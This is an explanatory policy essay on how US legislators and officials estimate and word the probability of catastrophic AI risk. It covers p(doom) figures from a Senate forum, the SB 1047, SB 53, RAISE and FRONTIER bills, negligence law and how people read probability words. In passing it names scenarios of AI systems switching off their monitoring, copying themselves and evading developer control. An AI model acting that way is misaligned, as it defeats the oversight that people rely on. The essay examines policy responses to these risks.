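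| Other leading AI systems don't raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1% | 50% |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1% | 10% |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |

Ng's result is a hundredth of the chance, based on RAND's figures, that a 3 km asteroid will hit the Earth within a century. But the probability in the second step is low only if other AI systems are reliable when one of them fails. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that makes one go rogue may affect the others too. His calculation also covers only one route to extinction. Ng calls it hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but believes the risk from this scenario is "vanishingly small" regardless.

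Because Ng shows the steps, a critic can say which one looks wrong and by how much, which isn't possible with a bare "zero" or with Bourgon's double digits.

Ng distrusts averages of expert opinion. He cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to argue that people asked about a disaster picture it vividly and so overestimate its probability. Policy Horizons Canada warned of the opposite bias in its 2024 survey, so a senator who knows only that people are biased can't tell whether to adjust the experts' figures up or down.

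Ng rated the danger lower in writing than any other participant, but he also made the clearest request for official probabilities. He asked Congress to fund agencies such as the Department of Energy and to require them to write realistic AI risk scenarios and "quantify the chance of each".

### Warnings and doubts in words

The more worried participants put their warnings in words rather than numbers. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) calls human extinction the "most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want. Because this claim is conditional, it is compatible with a p(doom) in double digits, even though it sounds more pessimistic. For example, if the condition has a 50% chance of holding, and extinction has a 60% chance when it does, the overall figure is 30%.

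*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) describes catastrophic outcomes as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and Bengio says all the academic work he knows of points that way. He wrote that decision-makers should act despite the uncertainty because the consequences could be drastic. Two months later the House of Lords committee rated existential risk a "remote chance". Their evidence overlapped, but without figures it is hard to tell whether Bengio and the committee disagreed by a factor of two or of a thousand.

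*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) calls further development towards AGI with current safety methods an "unacceptable risk". Russell and Bengio both wanted developers to be required to prove their systems safe before release, as drug companies are. This would shift the job of estimating the danger from Congress to the companies, but a regulator would still have to decide how much proof is enough. Russell concedes that "safe" is too vague for now and proposes starting by forbidding certain behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself onto other computers.

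The scientists from the two AI companies promised to measure risk. Mądry (2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*) said that OpenAI wanted to move from hypothetical scenarios to "data-driven predictions of catastrophic risk". Kaplan (2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*) described Anthropic's safety levels, which require stricter precautions as a model's potential to cause catastrophe grows. Kaplan did not consider the systems of 2023 an imminent concern. He said that making AI safe might turn out to be easy, but thought it crucial to prepare for less optimistic outcomes.

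The venture capitalist Martin Casado objected that people predict the end of humanity "with minimal or no data", but he offered little data for the opposite view in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023). He claimed, as reassurance, that the AI industry had "now solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. Kaplan, whose company was working on that problem, called it "very difficult" in a statement to the same forum.

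In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) writes that policymakers can't know which group of experts is right about the future, but will have to contend with the potential risks anyway. Omaar suggests an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to watch for signs of AGI.

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) gives no probability of an attack. Casagrande, whose company tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, reports that newer models answered dangerous questions better than older ones, but that nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to measure how much the models would help an attacker.

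### From the forum to the Senate roadmap

The prepared text of Schumer's opening remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), does not include his question about p(doom). In it, he promises a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and says that the aim is not to cause panic. His closing remarks, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023), contain no figure and don't mention that anyone gave one. He lists four points on which he thought everyone could agree, including that alignment research is "key to decreasing existential risk". The people who had answered zero could agree with that only if they hadn't meant zero literally, because a risk of zero can't be decreased.

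Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, according to Axios. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* quotes Todd Young, another host, as saying that there are many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a vocabulary and "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels."

The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a roadmap titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). In it, they gave the eighth forum the calmer title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". They called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence but gave no numerical estimate of the danger.

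They did ask for an estimate of something. The senators encouraged committees to define AGI, to characterize "the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks" it would pose, and to base policy on the result. A full estimate has one more part:

Expected harm = P(AGI) × P(disaster, given AGI) × size of the disaster

The roadmap explicitly calls for the first factor. The phrase "magnitude of the risks" could mean the second and third factors together or only the third, and Bourgon and Ng disagree most about the second. For the risks of AI systems in general, the senators preferred rules based on a system's capabilities, with "proxy metrics" where tests can't measure those capabilities directly.

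### What the bills ask for

Congress had already asked for likelihoods in its 2022 law on global catastrophic risks, which led to the RAND study. Since the forum, wording about probability has also reached the roadmap and at least two bills:

| Text | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | "likelihood of AGI development" | Whether AGI arrives |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | "likelihood of adverse AI incidents" | How a particular AI system behaves |
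| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "probability and magnitude" | A model's benefits and its catastrophic risks |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both took part in a July 2023 hearing at which Bengio and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified (U.S. Senate, 2023). Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test each system to collect data on how likely "adverse AI incidents" are.

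Tests produce frequencies. If a model switches off its monitoring in two out of 1,000 trials, testers can report a rate of 0.2% under those conditions. Estimating the chance of a disaster from that rate would still require a risk model.

The bill's definitions make the likelihood even harder to interpret. One kind of adverse incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case where an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500 arguably qualifies, so the likelihood for any current model would be close to 100%. Bengio and colleagues' definition covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Another kind of incident is "a risk of weaponization" by an adversary, and it isn't obvious what the likelihood of a risk would be.

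For the gravest dangers, that AI systems could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses the word "potential" rather than "likelihood". The programme would provide evaluations and risk assessments to help Congress determine that potential. Officials would also have to propose options, including nationalization, for use if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill doesn't define "likely", so two energy secretaries with the same evidence could disagree about whether superintelligence seemed likely.

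Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to a calculation. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

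Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. At a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 10% the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. An assessor who knows only that the disaster is "unlikely" can't tell which case applies, so applying the definition seems to take at least a rough figure, although the definition doesn't require one. A model with a 4% yearly chance of the same disaster would also pass, which many people would find alarming, and the definition includes no method for weighing lives against revenue.

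Under the bill, licensed private organisations independent of the AI industry would apply this standard to the largest developers. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Developers would publish frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They would also have to describe how they use a third party to assess the risk of crossing those thresholds, and these assessments resemble the forecasts in the EU's Code of Practice. The probability of harm would therefore matter most in the outside assessments.

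### Why personal figures seldom reach a draft

An expert can use a p(doom) to tell senators in a few seconds how worried they are. The number also gives reporters something to write about and is easy for others to reuse. At an event Senator Bernie Sanders held with AI experts, a questioner cited Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity" and asked whether such people were exaggerating, according to a transcript published by the newsletter Pekingnology. The questioner gave no deadline and none of Hinton's reasoning. Zeng Yi, one of two Chinese experts at the event, began his answer by saying that there is no proven way to keep superintelligence safe, which legislators can ask developers about.

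A warning can have the same effect without a numerical probability. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that a resigning Anthropic researcher jolted some lawmakers in September 2026 by saying that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

A law has to name an event, make someone responsible for preventing it and give officials something they can check. A personal p(doom) usually does none of this, and a drafter would also have to choose whose figure to use. Russian roulette, the lowest of Bourgon's examples, is about 1.7 million times as likely as Ng's scenario. The average of the two is about 8%, roughly half the higher figure, because the lower one adds almost nothing. Averaging would also combine estimates of different events.

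Legislators with very different estimates of p(doom) can still vote for the same test. Those who expect it to find nothing may support it to calm the debate, while those who expect it to find serious danger may want the warning. The bill's supporters don't have to agree on a probability, but they still have to decide how strict the law should be.

That decision divided lawmakers in September 2026. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, Schumer's successor as majority leader, were working on a bill that Cruz said would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Gold's sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, but someone who accepts Bourgon's estimate would find it far too narrow. Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, which would seem absurd to someone who accepts Ng's estimate.

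## State frontier AI laws: legal standards in place of probabilities

State legislators moved faster than Congress. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in August 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and another in September 2025, which he signed. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The drafters used numbers to define how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. For likelihood they used legal phrases such as "unreasonable risk", which leave companies, and eventually judges and juries, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

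### SB 1047 and "unreasonable risk"

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill that Newsom vetoed. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. A developer could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant one of the following:

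- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyber attacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- the same amount of harm from an AI model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The bill has no figure for "mass casualties", so its numerical threshold applies to money but not to lives.

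Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Every year a senior officer had to send the state's attorney general a signed statement assessing the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms the model might cause, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The assessment of that risk is the closest thing in the bill to a probability estimate, but the text does not rule out answering with a word such as "low" instead of a percentage.

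Developers also had 72 hours to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Developers could meet this duty without knowing how large the risk was, because a theft makes an attack more likely whether the chance beforehand was one in a million or one in 100.

Wiener weakened the developers' main duty twice as the bill moved through the legislature:

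| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model has a hazardous capability, or else adopt safeguards |
| June 2024 | Give "reasonable assurance" that it won't produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |

To exclude a possibility, a developer has to show that its probability is close to zero. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, predicted that most developers would be unable to do this before training a model. The change from "assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the standard from the result to the developer's conduct, and a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model. According to Consumer Watchdog, this change came in amendments that included several recommendations from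 Anthropic. All three versions banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### What the phrases mean in negligence law

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law, which covers harm caused by carelessness. According to a California Legislature analysis of AB 316, a later bill on AI liability, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and a reasonable person takes more care when harm is more likely or more serious.

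In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, *P* is the size of the reduction.

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the transcript of a hearing on SB 1047, provides a realistic figure for *B*. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, said that such tests cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. Suppose the tests and the repairs they lead to cost $2 million. They are worth the money if they reduce the probability of a cyberattack that would do $500 million in damage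 by at least 0.4 percentage points. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people, with each life valued at $10 million, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points is enough.

Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it explains why a single maximum probability would fit badly into a negligence standard. A 0.1% chance of disaster is unreasonable if a cheap repair would remove it, but it might be reasonable if the developer has already taken every sensible precaution and the model is very useful.

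Harm is also easier to measure than likelihood. After an attack, a court can count the dead and add up the repair bills, but it can't observe how probable the attack was the day before. The definition of critical harm also drew less dispute. At the hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that nobody had complained to her directly about it. However, the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, had called the $500 million threshold "remarkably high" in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes. It also pointed out that early tests could hardly show how much damage an attack would do. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, but the cost of the resulting blackout depends on the weather, the length of the outage and much else.

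### Computing power as a stand-in for likelihood

SB 1047 did use a number, 10^26 operations, partly in place of a probability. Wiener couldn't say how likely any model was to be dangerous, so he used size to decide which models to worry about. He told the Senate committee that the largest models of the day showed warning signs, and that without tests it was "impossible to rule out the chance" that the next generation would have hazardous capabilities. The UK's Government Office for Science had used almost the same words about existential risk. The wording is weak in both cases because it fits nearly any probability, but Wiener used it to justify testing, which costs little and may replace the uncertainty with evidence.

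The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, replied that some small models are more dangerous than large ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which supports the bill, partly agrees. It calls it "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, trained with roughly a tenth of the threshold computing power, could cause a critical harm, and adds that models above the threshold might be harmless. The committee's amendments therefore allow officials to change the threshold, starting in 2027.

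On the UK's probability yardstick, "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, which would be a very high probability for a product that millions of people were using. The California committee had no such scale and almost certainly meant a much lower probability.

### How supporters and opponents argued about likelihood

Six months after Chuck Schumer asked guests at his US Senate forum for their p(doom), supporters of SB 1047 in California relied mostly on the reputations of worried experts. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had told the state Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee responded by citing the experts' 2023 statement on extinction risk and endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton called the risks "very real". Neither endorsement gives a probability. They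 are decent evidence that the threat isn't imaginary, as the Chamber had claimed, but they don't show how large it is.

Supporters of SB 1047 did cite a survey. A press release from California State Senator Wiener's office reported that 70% of AI researchers wanted research to put more priority on safety, and that 73% had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into dangerous hands. These figures are shares of researchers, not probabilities of a disaster. They appear to come from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, whose 5% median was less relevant because the bill dealt with harms far smaller than extinction.

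Scientists who briefed lawmakers in August 2024 said AI could not yet help someone create a pandemic virus, according to Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, described the risk as small but still wanted to "close that vulnerability."

The best argument for the bill does not depend on a probability. Everyone in California already has a duty to take ordinary care, and it applies to a builder or a chemical company even if the company and its critics disagree about the probability of an accident. Wiener told the hearing that people could already sue a developer whose model someone else had used to do harm, although nobody knew how the courts would rule. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said the bill would clarify this duty. A company can run the tests and record the result even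 if it considers its model harmless, and any company that finds a danger has to deal with it. By Painter's figures, tests would add a few percent to the cost of a $100 million model, which people with very different estimates of the danger could accept.

Wiener also defended acting early. Jacqui Irwin, a member of the committee, asked what harm there would be in waiting until people knew the risks. He said that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media, and had ended up with a "complete disaster" on privacy. Both examples show that waiting can do harm if the worry turns out to be right, but those harms grew over many years and are partly reversible, and neither example shows that a catastrophe from AI is likely.

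Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made the most careful case against the bill in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She accepted that governments should guard against "demonstrable risks" but thought the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks". She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, citing a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, and plenty of evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that nobody had yet developed standard tests that would let a developer confidently confirm that a model could cause a critical harm.

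This last objection challenges the supporters' main argument. Reasonable care has a meaning in medicine or bridge building because doctors and engineers have long experience of what goes wrong and agreed ways to prevent it. AI developers in 2024 had no such experience or agreed methods. If nobody can estimate *P* even roughly, courts can't apply Hand's formula, and a company can't tell which precautions a court will later consider reasonable. Small developers and those who give their models away might stop altogether, and the public would then lose something even if the danger was never real.

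Lofgren's argument about evidence is weaker. In 2024 the most dangerous models the bill was meant to cover didn't exist yet, so both sides would have expected no casualties. The lack of casualties shows that existing models were fairly safe, but it is little evidence of how likely a model ten times the size was to be dangerous, and Lofgren offered no estimate of that either. KQED noted that some prominent people in the industry who had raised safety concerns in 2023 were calling the same worries science fiction by August 2024, when the bill was close to passing.

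A witness from a San Diego weather forecasting company testified at the June hearing that the state can't require developers to predict future harms. Unlike weather forecasters, who can check their predictions against the weather every day, AI developers have no such record for catastrophes.

### Newsom's veto and the call for evidence

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) accepts Wiener's main premise, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts. But Newsom refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) also quotes the message's requirement that any regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

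The two demands are in tension. If the state must act before the first catastrophe, its evidence has to come from tests, near misses and trends in what models can do. Someone then has to judge how likely those abilities are to lead to harm. For example, a trajectory analysis could show that by a certain year models will be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but not how many amateurs will try.

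Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting. For the harms in SB 1047, the model's abilities were probably a better guide to risk than its intended use. The setting does affect the probability of harm, and a model used only to summarise text is unlikely to disable the power grid. But developers release general-purpose models to people with many different purposes, and a criminal can misuse one outside the settings that regulators have labelled high-risk.

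After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics to advise on regulating frontier AI. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group studied many past cases and drew up principles for "evidence-based" legislation.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that failing to act now would have extremely serious consequences if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, which it treats as uncertain. Rishi Sunak made the same argument in 2023. Neither version helps determine how much to do.

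Bommasani and colleagues avoided most of that difficulty by choosing measures that impose little burden. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from AI Safety Newsletter, lists their near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A state can justify these even if disaster is very unlikely. They also produce the evidence that Newsom found missing, since a record of near misses is one of the few things that could let people estimate the likelihood of disaster instead of guessing.

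### SB 53 and "foreseeable and material risk"

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, put much of this advice into law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain model behavior, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With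 a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the exclusions, including harm from information that is already public and harm to which the model made no material contribution.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats the incidents listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk as alternatives to its threshold of 50 casualties. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would pose a catastrophic risk. The law requires both a listed incident and the harm, which makes a catastrophic risk much less probable than the summary suggests.

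SB 53 does not attach a percentage to "foreseeable" or "material". California's courts set a low bar for "foreseeable". In a 1983 case about a man hit by a car in a telephone booth, the state's supreme court held that an event can be foreseeable without being more probable than not. It only has to be likely enough that a thoughtful person would take it into account. "Material" is harder to define. In securities law, where companies must tell investors about material events, the US Supreme Court has said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. California's judges don't have to read SB 53 the same way, but if they did, a 0.1% chance of a million deaths could be material even if a 0.1% chance of 51 deaths were not.

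The phrase has less legal effect than "unreasonable risk" had in SB 1047, because SB 53 doesn't ban any model. According to Mayer Brown, developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents. Mayer Brown also says they must send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the official digest, which CalMatters reproduces, mentions only "a summary of any assessment", which large developers must send about their own internal use of the models. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but only to check whether companies followed their own protocols.

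The definition is slightly circular. A developer must assess and report catastrophic risks, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if it is material, and the developer can't know that until it has assessed the risk. A company that decides early that the chance of an attack is negligible may conclude that it has nothing to report. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this by requiring developers to assess four risks.

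SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to avoid numbers. If a company publishes an estimate of 0.1% and its internal documents contain one of 5%, a prosecutor has a strong case. The case is harder to make if the company only called the risk "low", because its lawyers can argue that 5% fits that description.

### New York's RAISE Act

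New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with wording closer to SB 1047. Here it is beside the two California texts:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for likelihood | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Unreasonable risk" |
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 people | At least 100 people |
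| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Bans release of a model that is too risky | Yes | No | Yes |

The act also contained a phrase that looks more like a probability. Future of Privacy Forum notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, and calls this a narrower standard than California's. Under the act's text, where another person inflicted harm with the model's help, that person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities.

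On the UK's yardstick, "probable" means 55 to 75%. If a New York court had read the word that way, a developer whose model had a 10% chance of helping a terrorist would not have been responsible for the attack. Lawyers often use "probable consequence" more loosely, for anything that follows naturally from an act. In that sense, a 10% chance might be enough to make the developer responsible. The two readings would have given developers very different reasons to be careful.

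Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. In Washington, the FRONTIER Act has since used California's wording and thresholds too.

### How small a risk is small enough?

A developer might estimate, as best it can, that its new model has a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to a critical harm. It could not have determined from SB 1047 whether it was allowed to release the model, and it can't determine from SB 53 whether the risk is material.

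Wiener came closest to an answer at the June hearing, when he said developers should look for "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk". This describes the kind of evidence needed more than how probable the risk must be. A danger can be concrete, in the sense that testers have watched a model perform every step of an attack, and still be very improbable because hardly anyone wants to carry it out.

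SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. A company's lawyers could use this list to advise it to document everything and do at least as much as its competitors. But all four considerations concern the company's procedures rather than how much risk remains after it has followed them. If the whole industry had accepted a 2% chance of mass casualties, an average company would have done fairly well on these considerations, though a court could still have found against it because the list was not conclusive.

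The Senate Judiciary Committee noted early on that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, which includes negligence, but worried that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that people would struggle to interpret them. It asked for "concrete benchmarks and standards", which other industries have. In aviation, for example, engineers can stop adding safeguards once a design meets the US regulator's numerical limit on catastrophic failures, but that limit rests on decades of data about how parts fail.

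Without such data, there is a good case for a flexible standard. A duty to drive safely adapts to fog and ice, which a fixed speed limit does not, but it is harder to follow because drivers must work out what it requires. If legislators had written "no more than 0.1%" into SB 1047, they would have been guessing at the number, and companies could have met the limit by adjusting their assumptions until their estimates fell below it.

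Drivers learn what safe driving means partly because courts have ruled on many crashes. Frontier AI developers would not get similar guidance until after the first disasters, and jurors who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Wiener had rejected strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. Under that rule, the jury would not have had to decide what was reasonable, and the company would have been left to estimate the probability of harm itself.

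Either rule works only if the company can pay. A developer worth $10 billion would lose the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. The worst outcome that supporters of SB 1047 had in mind was human extinction, which would leave no court to decide whether the risk had been reasonable.

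## Do readers learn as much from words as from numbers?

Most official statements about the likelihood of an AI disaster use words rather than numbers, such as "unreasonable" in a California bill and "remote" in a House of Lords report. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers use either. If readers learn as much from a phrase as from a percentage, officials can leave out the percentage without telling readers less.

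The usual argument for words such as "highly unlikely" is that they avoid false precision, since nobody can tell a 12% chance of losing control of AI from a 14% chance. Officials from many countries can also agree on a phrase more easily than on a percentage, which matters for documents such as the International AI Safety Report. The argument that phrases are harder to quote out of context is weak. People do repeat Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20%" without a deadline or any of the reasoning, but City AM's misleading "We can't rule out" headline in 2023 showed that the same can happen with words.

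Numbers can be compared, combined and checked. Suppose a disaster requires two independent failures and each is "unlikely". On the UK's probability yardstick, "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, so the chance of both failures is about 6 to 12%. A reader without the yardstick can't do this calculation. Even with the yardstick, no single phrase covers the answer, because part of the range falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely".

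Giving a numerical range also reduces much of the worry about false precision, because readers can see from a range like "between 1 and 10%" how imprecise the estimate is.

### How people read probability words

Sherman Kent, the CIA official who proposed a numerical scale for such phrases in 1964, became interested in the problem after a reader misunderstood an estimate from his own office. In March 1951 the office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then put the same question to the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80%.

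The board had worked through the text together and believed that it agreed. Words may make agreement easier only by letting each person read their own estimate into the same phrase, which leaves the disagreement in place. The phrase "serious possibility" also made the forecast impossible to score. No attack came, so the least worried member's estimate of 20 percent would have earned a good Brier score of 0.04, and the most worried member's 80 percent a poor 0.64.

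When the CIA surveyed analysts and policymakers about dozens of expressions, the policymakers' most common reading of "serious possibility" was 70%, and only 55% of them answered within ten points of that. They agreed much more on "unlikely", for which the most common answer was 20% and 79% answered within ten points of it.

The largest recent study is an online quiz described by Kucharski (2026), in *CAPphrase*. More than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, which the quiz presented in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers. Here they are beside the yardstick:

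| Phrase | Yardstick | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 95% | 90–99% |

The UK government says in its 2025 guidance that the yardstick's phrases match "an average reader's understanding" as closely as possible. For three of the seven phrases, however, the median survey answer falls outside the official band. Respondents also gave almost identical answers for "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", although the yardstick defines the second as at least twice as probable. In a separate survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of respondents put "highly unlikely"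 at 5 to 10%, again mostly below the official band.

Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that "realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases. Kent had already asked colleagues never to put an adjective in front of "possibility".

The people who took the quiz chose to do so. Thimons notes that they were mostly native English speakers from Britain and the United States, and highly educated, so they may have had more practice with such phrases than the general public. They also saw the phrases without context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe, and as a lower one when the event is rarer. Human extinction is extremely severe and has never happened, so it is hard to guess which effect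 would be stronger.

### Whether printing the percentages helps

The obvious remedy is to tell readers what the words mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested three ways of doing this with 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

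One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the official American table of percentages, and a third could hover over the phrase to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% shared ten points with the official 5 to 20%, out of the 19 that the two ranges covered together, and so scored 53%. This method marks people down for being precise. Someone who reads "likely" as 60 to 75% is entirely within the official 55 to 80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore reanalysed the data, counting how much of each reader's range lay inside the official one:

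| What readers saw | Average overlap, original measure | Average overlap, Mandel and Irwin's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

On both measures, numbers in brackets help readers far more than a table does. The main reason seems to be that people don't look things up. Only 47% of those given a link to the table clicked it even once, and those who did clicked it for an average of two sentences out of eight.

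The UK's 2023 papers on frontier AI printed the yardstick at the back, the format closest to the table in this experiment. Putting the numbers in brackets after each term would have added a few characters each time, and would probably have exposed the mismatch between "highly unlikely" and "very low likelihood" in the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) paper.

Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" after its probability phrases between 2004 and 2011. Its members resisted at first because percentages might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the figures, and the unit's head reported that everyone paid more attention to the judgements.

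### Words that argue for a side

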